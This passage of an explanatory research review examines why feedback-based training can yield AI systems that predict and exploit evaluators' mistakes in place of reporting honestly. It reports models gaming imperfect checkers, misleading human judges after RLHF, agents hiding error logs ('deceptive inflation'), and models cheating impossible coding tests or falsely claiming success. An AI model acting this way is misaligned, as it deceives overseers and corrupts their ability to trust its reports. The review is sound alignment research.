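| Has an obvious fault (in training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a hidden fault (not in training) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Both policies earn the full reward on the first two rows, no matter how many examples of these cases the developers collect. The table describes a system that can itself find the hidden fault. If it couldn't, even the honest policy would call the code correct.

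The third row shows a case of *goal misgeneralisation*. A system misgeneralises its goal if it does as well as possible by the training objective on the training cases, but competently pursues a different goal on new ones, with very poor results by the original objective. The evaluation simulator is still skilled when the fault is hidden, because it accurately predicts the engineer's verdict, but the developers wanted it to be skilled at finding faults. Astral Codex Ten describes another case, in which a robot trained to put strawberries in a metal bucket instead learns to throw red things at bright objects. It later pulls off someone's red nose and throws it at a streetlight.

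Friedl and colleagues first prove a general result about goals (their Lemma 1). They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Suppose the two objectives diverge substantially outside those distributions, and training may output any system that is optimal on them. Then training may output a system that pursues the wrong objective on new cases.

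The proof constructs such a system, one that is perfect at the second objective everywhere. Because the same policies are best for both objectives during training, this system is also perfect at the first objective during training, so training may output it. But it does very badly at the first objective in cases where the two diverge.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to questions and answers. The first objective rewards the answer that is most probably true, and the second rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the same policies are best for both objectives. On any distribution outside training where the evaluator does make mistakes, the two objectives favour different policies. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may therefore produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues also show, in Theorem 5.1,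 that training is certain to produce the evaluation simulator if the training verdicts contain learnable mistakes.

The paper's title overstates the theorem. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. An indifferent method may still produce an honest system, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. It concludes that a developer who can't rule out the evaluation simulator can't be certain of avoiding it, which is close to what the definition already says. In their abstract, they state the result for any feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour. This follows only if every such method is indifferent, and we have to study real training methods to find out whether they are.

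The theorem is still useful because it shows that developers who rely on behaviour alone need either training cases that separate the two policies or some reason to expect training to favour the honest one when the cases don't. It leaves open the possibility of using more than behaviour, for example by reading a model's internal states.

### Whether better labels can separate the policies

Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that an honest reporter would match and a human simulator would get wrong. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then labels the result and, knowing the plan, can label it correctly even when the watchers are wrong.

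Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training will penalize it.

This defeats the simplest human simulator. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, and it would then answer correctly about every trick a human operator could devise. It would still fail if the vault's own AI exploited some fact about transistors that no human knows. An operator's trick might occasionally fool the predictor too, but then the honest reporter would also give the wrong answer, so such cases give the honest reporter no advantage.

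The developers could go further and let AI assistants teach the operator new science, but the reporter might then imitate a person with that education. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could still learn things in training that the assistants can't teach with a similar amount of computing. In their example, a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could well take much more computing to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold.

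These improvements are all worth making because they shrink the set of cases where the two policies differ, but they don't remove the difficulty. Some process has to produce the labels, and a system can learn to predict that process. Its predictions will then be right only as far as the process is reliable. For this reason, Friedl and colleagues define the evaluation simulator broadly enough to cover evaluators other than people.

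The difference between the two policies would not matter if the evaluator were reliable on every case the system meets, because the policies would then never differ. The experiments with planted errors suggest that evaluators are not close to that reliable. Even rare mistakes can matter a great deal when a system searches for highly rated plans, because the search tends to find bad plans that look good, so a reporter that is wrong about one plan in a million may be wrong about the plan the vault selects.

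### How training might break the tie

The weakest premise is the fourth, that training makes no equally successful policy more likely than another. Training starts from particular parameter values and changes them in small steps, which makes some rules much easier to reach than others. Researchers often describe the result as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn rules that have short descriptions. This bias would explain why a learner ends up with "green" and not "grue". In the vault case, the outcome depends on whether honest reporting or simulating the evaluator is simpler.

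Christiano has given reasons to expect an honest reporter and reasons to expect a human simulator. The argument for honesty is that the predictor has already determined where the diamond is, so the reporter only needs to put that into words. A human simulator needs a model of everything people believe about the world and of how they draw conclusions from a video. For a narrow question like the location of a diamond, translating one or two concepts looks much simpler than reproducing a whole human mind.

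He argues the opposite in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A system that understands the world well enough will already have a model of people, because people are part of the world. To simulate the evaluator, it only has to find one relatively simple thing in that model, the answer that will go into the training set. Answering honestly instead requires rules for translating its internal model into ordinary language, and specifying what words mean takes a lot of information.

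Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Adding a simulation of the evaluator takes 1,000 more bits, while adding honest reporting instead takes 10,000 more. A learner with a strict preference for simplicity halves a policy's probability for each additional bit. It would initially treat the simulator as 2^9,000 times as probable as the honest policy, a number with 2,710 digits. Correct labels would not change that ratio, because both policies fit them perfectly.

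The figures are assumed for the sake of argument, not measured, and real training doesn't follow this rule exactly. The size of the ratio mostly shows how sensitive the outcome is to the assumptions. If honest reporting took 1,000 bits and simulation 10,000, the same calculation would favour honesty by the same factor.

Whether honest translation or human simulation is simpler depends heavily on whether the system already contains a good model of people. A predictor that had only ever dealt with locks and alarms might not, and a human simulator would then need extra complexity to build one. A chatbot has learned from an immense amount of human writing, so its simulator could reuse the model of people it already has and add very little. The description of how people reason about a vault stays the same length however capable the predictor becomes, but the translation may get longer as the predictor's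 picture of the world grows more elaborate, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this. If that is right, simplicity could favour honesty in modest systems and simulation in very capable ones, and an experiment on today's models would be a poor guide to later ones.

Christiano also proposed a way to cancel the simulator's advantage. Developers would train one system with two outputs, one honest and one that simulates the evaluator. They would first specify half of the world model and both outputs, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. They would then specify the rest, including the facts about people, on the condition that the two outputs agree on the training cases. Very few possible models of people describe them as using words correctly, so this condition rules out most options and shortens the second half by about 10,000 bits, to N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the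 same as for the simulator alone.

He said this could at best put honesty on an equal footing with the alternative, and that he needed a second set of more carefully labelled data to favour honesty. He also called his assumptions somewhat heroic. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of later work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them.

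Developers could also penalise computing time, which Christiano and colleagues thought more promising than penalising complexity. An honest reporter can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while a human simulator must work through a person's reasoning from scratch. The advantage disappears if looking up the answer means consulting a large part of a model with, say, ten trillion elements, or if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation.

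Pressure to answer quickly can also reward a bad shortcut. Suppose a robber disables the camera, then takes the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. The predictor can work out early in its calculations that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it can only work out later whether the robber takes it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will finish sooner, but may give the wrong answer.

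*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the vault problem, describes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A situation with a real diamond and one with a fake can produce identical videos. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, but an honest reporter can tell them apart, so its answers can vary more. However, a reporter could also vary its answers in ways unrelated to the diamond.

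So the fourth premise is false if it means that training favours no policy over another. It is much harder to reject if it means that developers don't know which policy training favours, and that is the version the theorem needs. In 2021 Christiano reported, from seven years of conversations, that a large share of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the idea. He disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest case in which honesty fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

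### When the machine's concepts differ from ours

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Under these assumptions, the system may have different beliefs about the diamond than its developers do, but it has a variable for the diamond's location. Real systems may not meet these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things and categories that a model of the world uses.

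Some mismatches between a person's picture of the world and a predictor's are easy to translate. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space, and a short rule connects the two. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents the world in terms of molecules, then atoms, then physical fields, because the reporter has to translate through more layers to identify the diamond. A system might also have no representation at the human level. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

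They worry most about mismatches that fit neither pattern. Researchers can recognise only some of the structures inside a large language model. Some of its computation may have no short explanation in human terms, and this could become more common as models surpass people. The model would still answer in fluent English, but developers couldn't easily tell whether its words described its own conclusions or a person's likely reply.

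A mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's makes honest reporting more complicated. It does not complicate the human simulator, which needs only the predicted video and a model of how people interpret videos, and so never has to translate the predictor's other concepts. The case for expecting simplicity to favour honesty therefore weakens as the concepts differ more. Goodman's solution does not help either, because people settle on "green" through a long shared history of using it, and a machine whose concepts came from a different process may not share that history.

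Under the definition, an honest system reports the value it considers most probable for a variable. If no part of the system's model corresponds to that variable, there is no such value to report, and it can become unclear what honesty means. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. So the theorem doesn't show whether honesty is attainable in these cases.

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid the worst of this by limiting themselves to plain questions. They count a reporter as having failed only if the system understands the question, the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and the system has the information to know that. The question of whether a diamond is in a room fits this test fairly well. A machine may represent the world in terms of atoms, but if it can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room", it has enough to understand the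 question. Whether a company is well run or a patient is living a good life depends far more on human categories, so a mismatch between those categories and the machine's could leave no single correct translation.

Even for plain questions, someone has to find the right translation. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but with the program they might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years. The correct match could be obvious once someone saw it. Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with that hope and wanted an account of how people would recognise the right match for any model they might be given. Without one, developers would have to accept whichever translation gives answers that look right to them, and a human simulator's answers would look right too.

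## What training does with predictable human mistakes

In the vault and code-checking examples, every training label was correct. In practice people mislabel some cases, and the effect on training depends mainly on whether a learner can predict their mistakes.

### One hundred questions, ten wrong labels

Suppose a reviewer labels 100 short programs as working or faulty and gets 10 wrong. If the mistakes are random slips, nothing about a program indicates that its label is wrong. An honest policy that knows which programs work matches 90 labels. No policy can match more on average, because changing a correct answer to an incorrect one would lose a match about nine times in ten. A large model could memorise the ten slips, but that wouldn't help it with new programs.

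Now suppose the reviewer makes no random mistakes but always forgets about leap years, and 10 of the programs fail only on 29 February. The honest policy still matches 90 labels. The evaluation simulator matches all 100, because it predicts that this reviewer will pass those 10. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the simulator. The developer sees only that one policy scores higher than the other.

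If three reviewers each make mistakes independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but voting does not correct a mistake that all three make, such as forgetting about leap years.

The simulator's advantage also grows with the amount of data. Suppose an idealised learner halves a policy's probability for each additional bit of description, and the honest policy's description is 9,000 bits shorter than the simulator's. If 10% of the labels contain predictable errors, the honest policy needs about 0.47 extra bits per label to record them as exceptions. The simulator needs no extra bits to predict them, so it becomes more probable than the honest policy after about 19,000 labels. If only 1% of the labels contain errors, this takes about 111,000 labels. Careful labelling delays the change, but with enough data it still happens.

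Human inconsistency can look random and still have a pattern. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent annotators in two datasets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out. However, judgements of harm have no established correct answers, so the result doesn't show which verdicts were mistaken.

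### The general result for an optimal learner

The leap-year example is a simple case of Theorem 5.1, which Friedl and colleagues proved alongside their result about perfect labels. It concerns *robustly capable* systems, meaning those whose answers earn the highest possible expected reward on every distribution of cases. If the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, for some question in training,

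most probable verdict, given what the system observes ≠ most probable fact, given what the system observes

Suppose the system finds the leap-year fault and is 95% sure that the program is faulty, but 90% sure that the reviewer will pass it. Answering "faulty" earns the reward in 10% of such cases and "working" in 90%, so an optimal system answers "working" although it considers this false. The evaluation simulator was one possible outcome of training with perfect labels, but when reviewers make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, no honest system is optimal.

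Random slips don't meet the definition, because the most probable verdict on a faulty program is still "faulty". Some predictable weaknesses don't meet it either. A reviewer who misses 40% of leap-year faults still catches most of them, so a system that is sure of the fault does better by reporting it. On yes-or-no questions like these, the theorem applies only if the reviewer is wrong more often than right about some recognisable kind of case.

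Optimality is a strong assumption. A real learner may never discover the leap-year pattern, and strong models trained by weaker ones do not copy all of their teachers' errors. The theorem gives no estimate of how close an imperfect system comes to simulating its evaluator. It does imply that a more capable learner won't solve the problem, since it would be better at finding the pattern.

### Which mistakes a learner exploits

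Researchers can test this with programs as evaluators, because they can insert errors into a checker that is otherwise exact. An evaluator makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one. For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the course of training from one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

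If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. Right answers then earn 0.7 more reward than wrong ones on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect checker. The difference is smaller but still favours right answers, so learning mostly slows down. At J = 0 right and wrong answers earn the same on average, so there is nothing to learn, and below 0 wrong answers earn more.

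*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and found that the pattern of errors matters more than their frequency. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when they flipped 30%, so tolerance for random errors varies a lot between models.

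J is an average, so it can look good even if the checker always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, as long as such answers are rare when training starts. If the checker above has this flaw, a system that gives only those wrong answers earns 1 point per attempt, while a system that is always right earns 0.9.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When they made the checker reject correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using the format and still learned arithmetic. In another run, the checker accepted any reply containing the word "Certainly". The model began its replies with it and still did most of the working correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer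 code and made up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.

The two words had such different effects because saying "Certainly" didn't interfere with the arithmetic, whereas the fake code replaced it. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the checker made very few false positives at the start, so developers can't rely on a low error rate measured before training.

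Errors that nobody planted can be much less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 Python tasks, rewarding one group with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about 105 extra tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups' pass rates on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. About half of the suspect programs that the weaker tests rewarded were actually wrong. The share of such programs stayed level from the first training steps, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes, so the models did not appear to be learning to exploit gaps in the tests.

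The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger ones might behave differently. The errors were also milder than in the leap-year example, because a correct program normally passes weak tests too and so earns at least as much reward as a wrong one. In the leap-year example, the reviewer marks the true answer as wrong, so a model gets less reward for answering honestly.

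### Outputs that become more convincing

The best-known experiment with people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a Python program. The 35 people recruited for the reading task had three minutes to judge an answer, and the 10 students recruited for the programming task had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

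For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one learned from general preferences between chatbot replies and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
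|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 59.2%, 51.8% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 57.1%, 41.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 68.7%, 54.3% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three rows. In the second row, the evaluators became less accurate than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less often. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

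The experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can only judge how plausible an argument sounds. The original paper's first author told them that this was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

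Chandna and colleagues repeated the first reading set-up with full passages and a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two set-ups, and they accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained against a judge that can't check them, but those results are weak evidence that ordinary training does the same when the model and the judge have the information they need.

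*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports parts of the claim. Training on feedback raised the share of replies with the top rating to over 80%. In a test about marketplace products, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The experiment measured misleading language, so it doesn't show how many of the high ratings were mistaken.

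Much of the newer evidence concerns AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the bare phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve replies that opened this way. A person would notice that failure, but others are subtler. In one case, a model was trained against a judge that scores each step of an argument. When researchers rephrased the trained model's replies, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the apparent progress was in the style of the replies.

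### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators also make predictable mistakes when some of the relevant events are out of their sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who compares two runs of an AI agent by reading their logs. After reading a log, the evaluator has beliefs about what probably happened and judges the log by its expected value:

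apparent value of log o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over every possible course of events s

G(s) is the real value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s after reading the log o. The log's apparent value is the average of G(s) weighted by these probabilities. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of rewards. Even with unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest apparent value.

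In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5 points, a failure with the error hidden −6, and no attempt 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log might think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried. The evaluator would then score the empty log at −3, so the agent does better by hiding its failures. Hiding a failure lowers the agent's score only if the evaluator considers a hidden failure more than five times as likely as no attempt.

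Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. It occurs when evaluators overestimate a policy more than they overestimate a reference policy, and the policy looks better as a result. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which a policy makes evaluators underestimate it less but actually performs worse. For example, suppose another package installs without leaving any message. A suspicious evaluator assumes that the agent skipped it, so the agent turns on a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan next steps.

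Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Take a policy that is best by apparent value but not by real value, and another that is best by real value but not by apparent value. Compared with the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity:

average apparent value = average real value + average overestimation − average underestimation

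The first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower real value, so it must lead the evaluator to overestimate more or underestimate less than the other policy does. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Like Theorem 5.1, the result applies to optimal policies and doesn't establish how large the loss will be. The gap would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but few evaluators know that much.

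Developers could instead give the learner a description of what the evaluator sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training that used the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. Training with exact beliefs can still fail because a successful installation of the graphics software leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two possibilities equally likely, adding 10 points to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other changes none of the evaluator's comparisons, so the comparisons can't determine whether people mind the suppression. The package example has no such ambiguity, so knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough.

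### Why the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss

Suppose AI systems write 1,000 research reports, of which 800 are sound. Another 100 contain an obvious error that reviewers catch 95% of the time, and the last 100 contain a subtle error that they catch 20% of the time. If reviewers approve all the sound reports, they approve 885 reports, including 5 with obvious errors and 80 with subtle ones. The share of reports with errors falls from 20% to just under 10%, but 94% of the remaining errors are subtle. A second review of the same kind would therefore catch about 24% of the remaining errors, whereas the first caught 57.5% of the original ones.

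Training on approval works like a repeated filter, because it makes approved outputs more probable. Human researchers also want approval, but it shapes their work less directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as one reason to expect errors in AI-written safety research to be better hidden than those in human work.

A system that writes its own outputs can exploit a reviewer's mistakes more than one that only answers yes or no. If a reviewer misses 40% of leap-year faults, a yes-or-no system can gain little from that. A system that writes programs can learn to produce whichever kind of fault the reviewer misses most often, especially if sound programs are hard to write. When a task is impossible, a failure that looks like success may be the only way to earn the reward. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude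 Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many errors of this sort fairly easily.

Some evidence suggests that this will get harder. One AI verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing them got stronger. The drop reflects the strength of the models and doesn't isolate the effect of training against the verifier. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong programs harder to read and removed some of the faults that evaluators looked for first. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find. The experiment capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

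Developers can limit training pressure on a policy by penalising it for moving away from its starting model. *Rate or Fate?* finds that this penalty can prevent an extreme collapse, but it can't make a misleading evaluator informative.

### Training only on clear-cut comparisons

In 2021 Christiano suggested leaving uncertain judgments out of training. The system would produce two answers, and developers would discard the pair unless evaluators were confident that one was unambiguously worse. A mistake could then push the system away from honesty only if evaluators were confident that a good, honest answer was the worse one.

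Training on comparisons also removes a less obvious reason to model the evaluator. A system that learns to reproduce people's written answers has to predict which of many correct phrasings a person will choose, and knowing how that person thinks helps. Comparisons don't reward that knowledge, because neither of two correct phrasings is clearly worse.

Christiano wanted to avoid only the labelling errors that the system could identify, and didn't expect perfect labels. Suppose a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind a table. If the system hasn't detected the chair either, the wrong label doesn't reward it for concealing anything. The label does harm if the system has detected the chair and can predict that the person will miss it.

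In the 100-question example, suppose the reviewer feels unsure about 27 programs, including 7 of the 10 with leap-year faults. Discarding the labels for those 27 leaves 73, of which 3 are wrong. The honest policy matches 70 and the evaluation simulator matches all 73, so training still favours the simulator. The two policies would tie only if the reviewer felt unsure about all ten faulty programs, and the remaining labels would then favour neither policy, as would perfect labels.

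The remedy therefore depends on people being unsure when they are wrong, but they are often confident. The PhD students who judged planted errors reported high confidence while getting about 39% of them wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the model led evaluators to accept more wrong answers with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, so a strict confidence threshold would have removed more of the errors than in the reading task. The payments discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%, so these figures are only a rough measure of how sure they felt.

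Christiano hoped the system could help by explaining how its evaluators had gone wrong. The evaluators would only need to find the explanation plausible enough to withhold a confident verdict. But a system could also invent such explanations. He accepted that the training wouldn't penalise plausible ones, though it wouldn't favour them either. He had no finished procedure and said it wasn't obvious to him that the problem could be solved.

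Clear-cut comparisons give no guidance on cases where people can't tell which answer is better, which include many hard-to-supervise tasks. An answer too obscure to judge never loses a clear-cut comparison, so training doesn't penalise obscurity. If the reviewer withholds judgement on every program with a leap-year fault, the system learns about faults only from programs where the reviewer could see them. It might learn to report every fault it finds, or only those the reviewer would notice.

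## Inferring what people want from choices that contain mistakes

A system trained to match a reviewer's verdicts can learn to repeat the reviewer's mistakes. Developers could instead treat the verdicts as evidence of what the reviewer wants. For example, a reviewer who approves every payroll program that fails on 29 February presumably wants payroll to work every day but forgets about leap years. A system that understood this could correct for the mistake and do what the reviewer wants. But it would need a model of the mistakes people make, which it cannot learn from the verdicts alone.

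### Choices as noisy evidence

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000. Some researchers use the method only to copy an expert, in which case the inferred reward doesn't have to match the expert's real aims. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate focus mainly on using it to find out what someone wants, which does require a match.

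Any such method has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. One of the most common assumptions is the *noisy-choice model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action includes its immediate reward and the later rewards it leads to. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose soup is worth 2 to someone and a sandwich 1. With β = 3, exp(6) is about 403 and exp(3) about 20, so the person picks soup with probability 403 / (403 + 20), or 95%. With β = 0, each option is equally likely. For two options and β = 1, this choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, so ordinary reward models are already based on the same assumption.

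Inverse reinforcement learning uses the formula to infer values from choices. If someone has soup on 90 days out of 100, then β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. They may like soup much more and choose carelessly, or like it slightly more and choose carefully, but soup ranks first in both cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that misjudging a person's randomness in this way only rescales the inferred reward.

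The model allows for random slips, which become rarer as the stakes rise, but not for blind spots. If the reviewer passes nine out of ten programs that have leap-year faults, the same calculation makes passing such a program worth 2.2/β more to the reviewer than rejecting it, so the system would treat the blind spot as a preference for leap-year faults.

### The easy goal inference problem

More data may not fix this. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation, in any reasonable form, to what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this easy version was wide open.

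The table lists everything the person would do, including what they would say if asked about their goals, but it doesn't mark which entries are mistakes. Perfect predictions of the person only let a system do as well as they do. To do better, it also needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of their behaviour to discard. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

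Developers can't train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because correctly predicting a person's mistake also counts as accurate. It is also unclear what a person without faults would do. Christiano suspected that the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't the kind of answer developers need. He thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

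He accepted that simple models of human error work in narrow domains. Drivers going from one place to another behave roughly rationally, so a system can learn their aims well enough. He doubted that such models would work for designing a city or running a company. People also have trouble judging individual decisions in those fields, so the method is least dependable where developers most need an alternative to direct human judgment.

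### Three agents who act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated the difficulty mathematically. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and lapse. The person's behaviour is then π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

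Suppose Alice always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description of Alice | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Tea |
| Anti-rational coffee lover | −1 | 0 | Lowest value | Tea |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the values | Tea |

An assistant should bring Alice tea if she loves tea and coffee if she loves coffee. If she chooses out of habit, she doesn't care which it brings. Asking her won't settle which of these is true, because answering is another action. If she loves coffee but is anti-rational in everything she does, she will also tell the assistant that she loves tea.

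The same construction works for behaviour of any complexity. If whatever the person does in each situation earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a rational agent maximising points will act exactly like the person. So will an agent that picks the lowest score when the points are reversed, and an agent with no goal that follows the same list of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 shows more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour.

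An assistant can't avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously, either. Whatever it does, there is some possible goal under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause under any goal.

The three versions of Alice act alike in every possible situation, so observing more of her behaviour cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity is deeper than the one in the vault, where a correct label on a fake diamond would distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator.

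### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

The anti-rational coffee lover seems contrived, so a natural response is to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Suppose that the shortest description of everything Alice would ever do takes 1,000,000 bits, and that simple operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, take 50 bits each.

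Describing the creature of habit then takes about 1,000,050 bits, with 1,000,000 for Alice's behaviour and 50 to say that she ignores her goals. No pair can be much shorter. Running the planner on the reward reproduces Alice's behaviour, so any pair, plus 50 bits of instructions to run it, describes that behaviour and must take at least 1,000,000 bits. The shortest pair therefore takes at least 999,950 bits, and the creature of habit is within 100 bits of it.

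A realistic account of Alice's goals and failings is probably much longer, because it has to specify exactly where and how badly she goes wrong. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would need the size of that effect and of many others. It would also have to include judgments that people dispute. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture with qualitative support, since proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable account.

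Another difficulty doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the right account of Alice gives a second account that fits equally well and takes only a few extra bits to specify. A strict preference for brevity might still choose between them, but when the difference is so small, which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. Penalising computing time as well doesn't rule out the account of Alice as a creature of habit, which only has to reproduce what she does.

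*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns they have learned from their society, and that they construct their preferences afresh from memory, identity and the situation. Its case rests partly on Occam's razor, because a theory of rational choice needs both a mechanism that maximises something and a goal for every context, whereas pattern completion is a single mechanism. If this is right, there may be no fixed goal behind people's mistakes. But people still regard some of their own actions as mistakes, and any useful theory has to allow for that. For example, a reviewer who sees the payroll fail on 29 February will say that they missed the fault.

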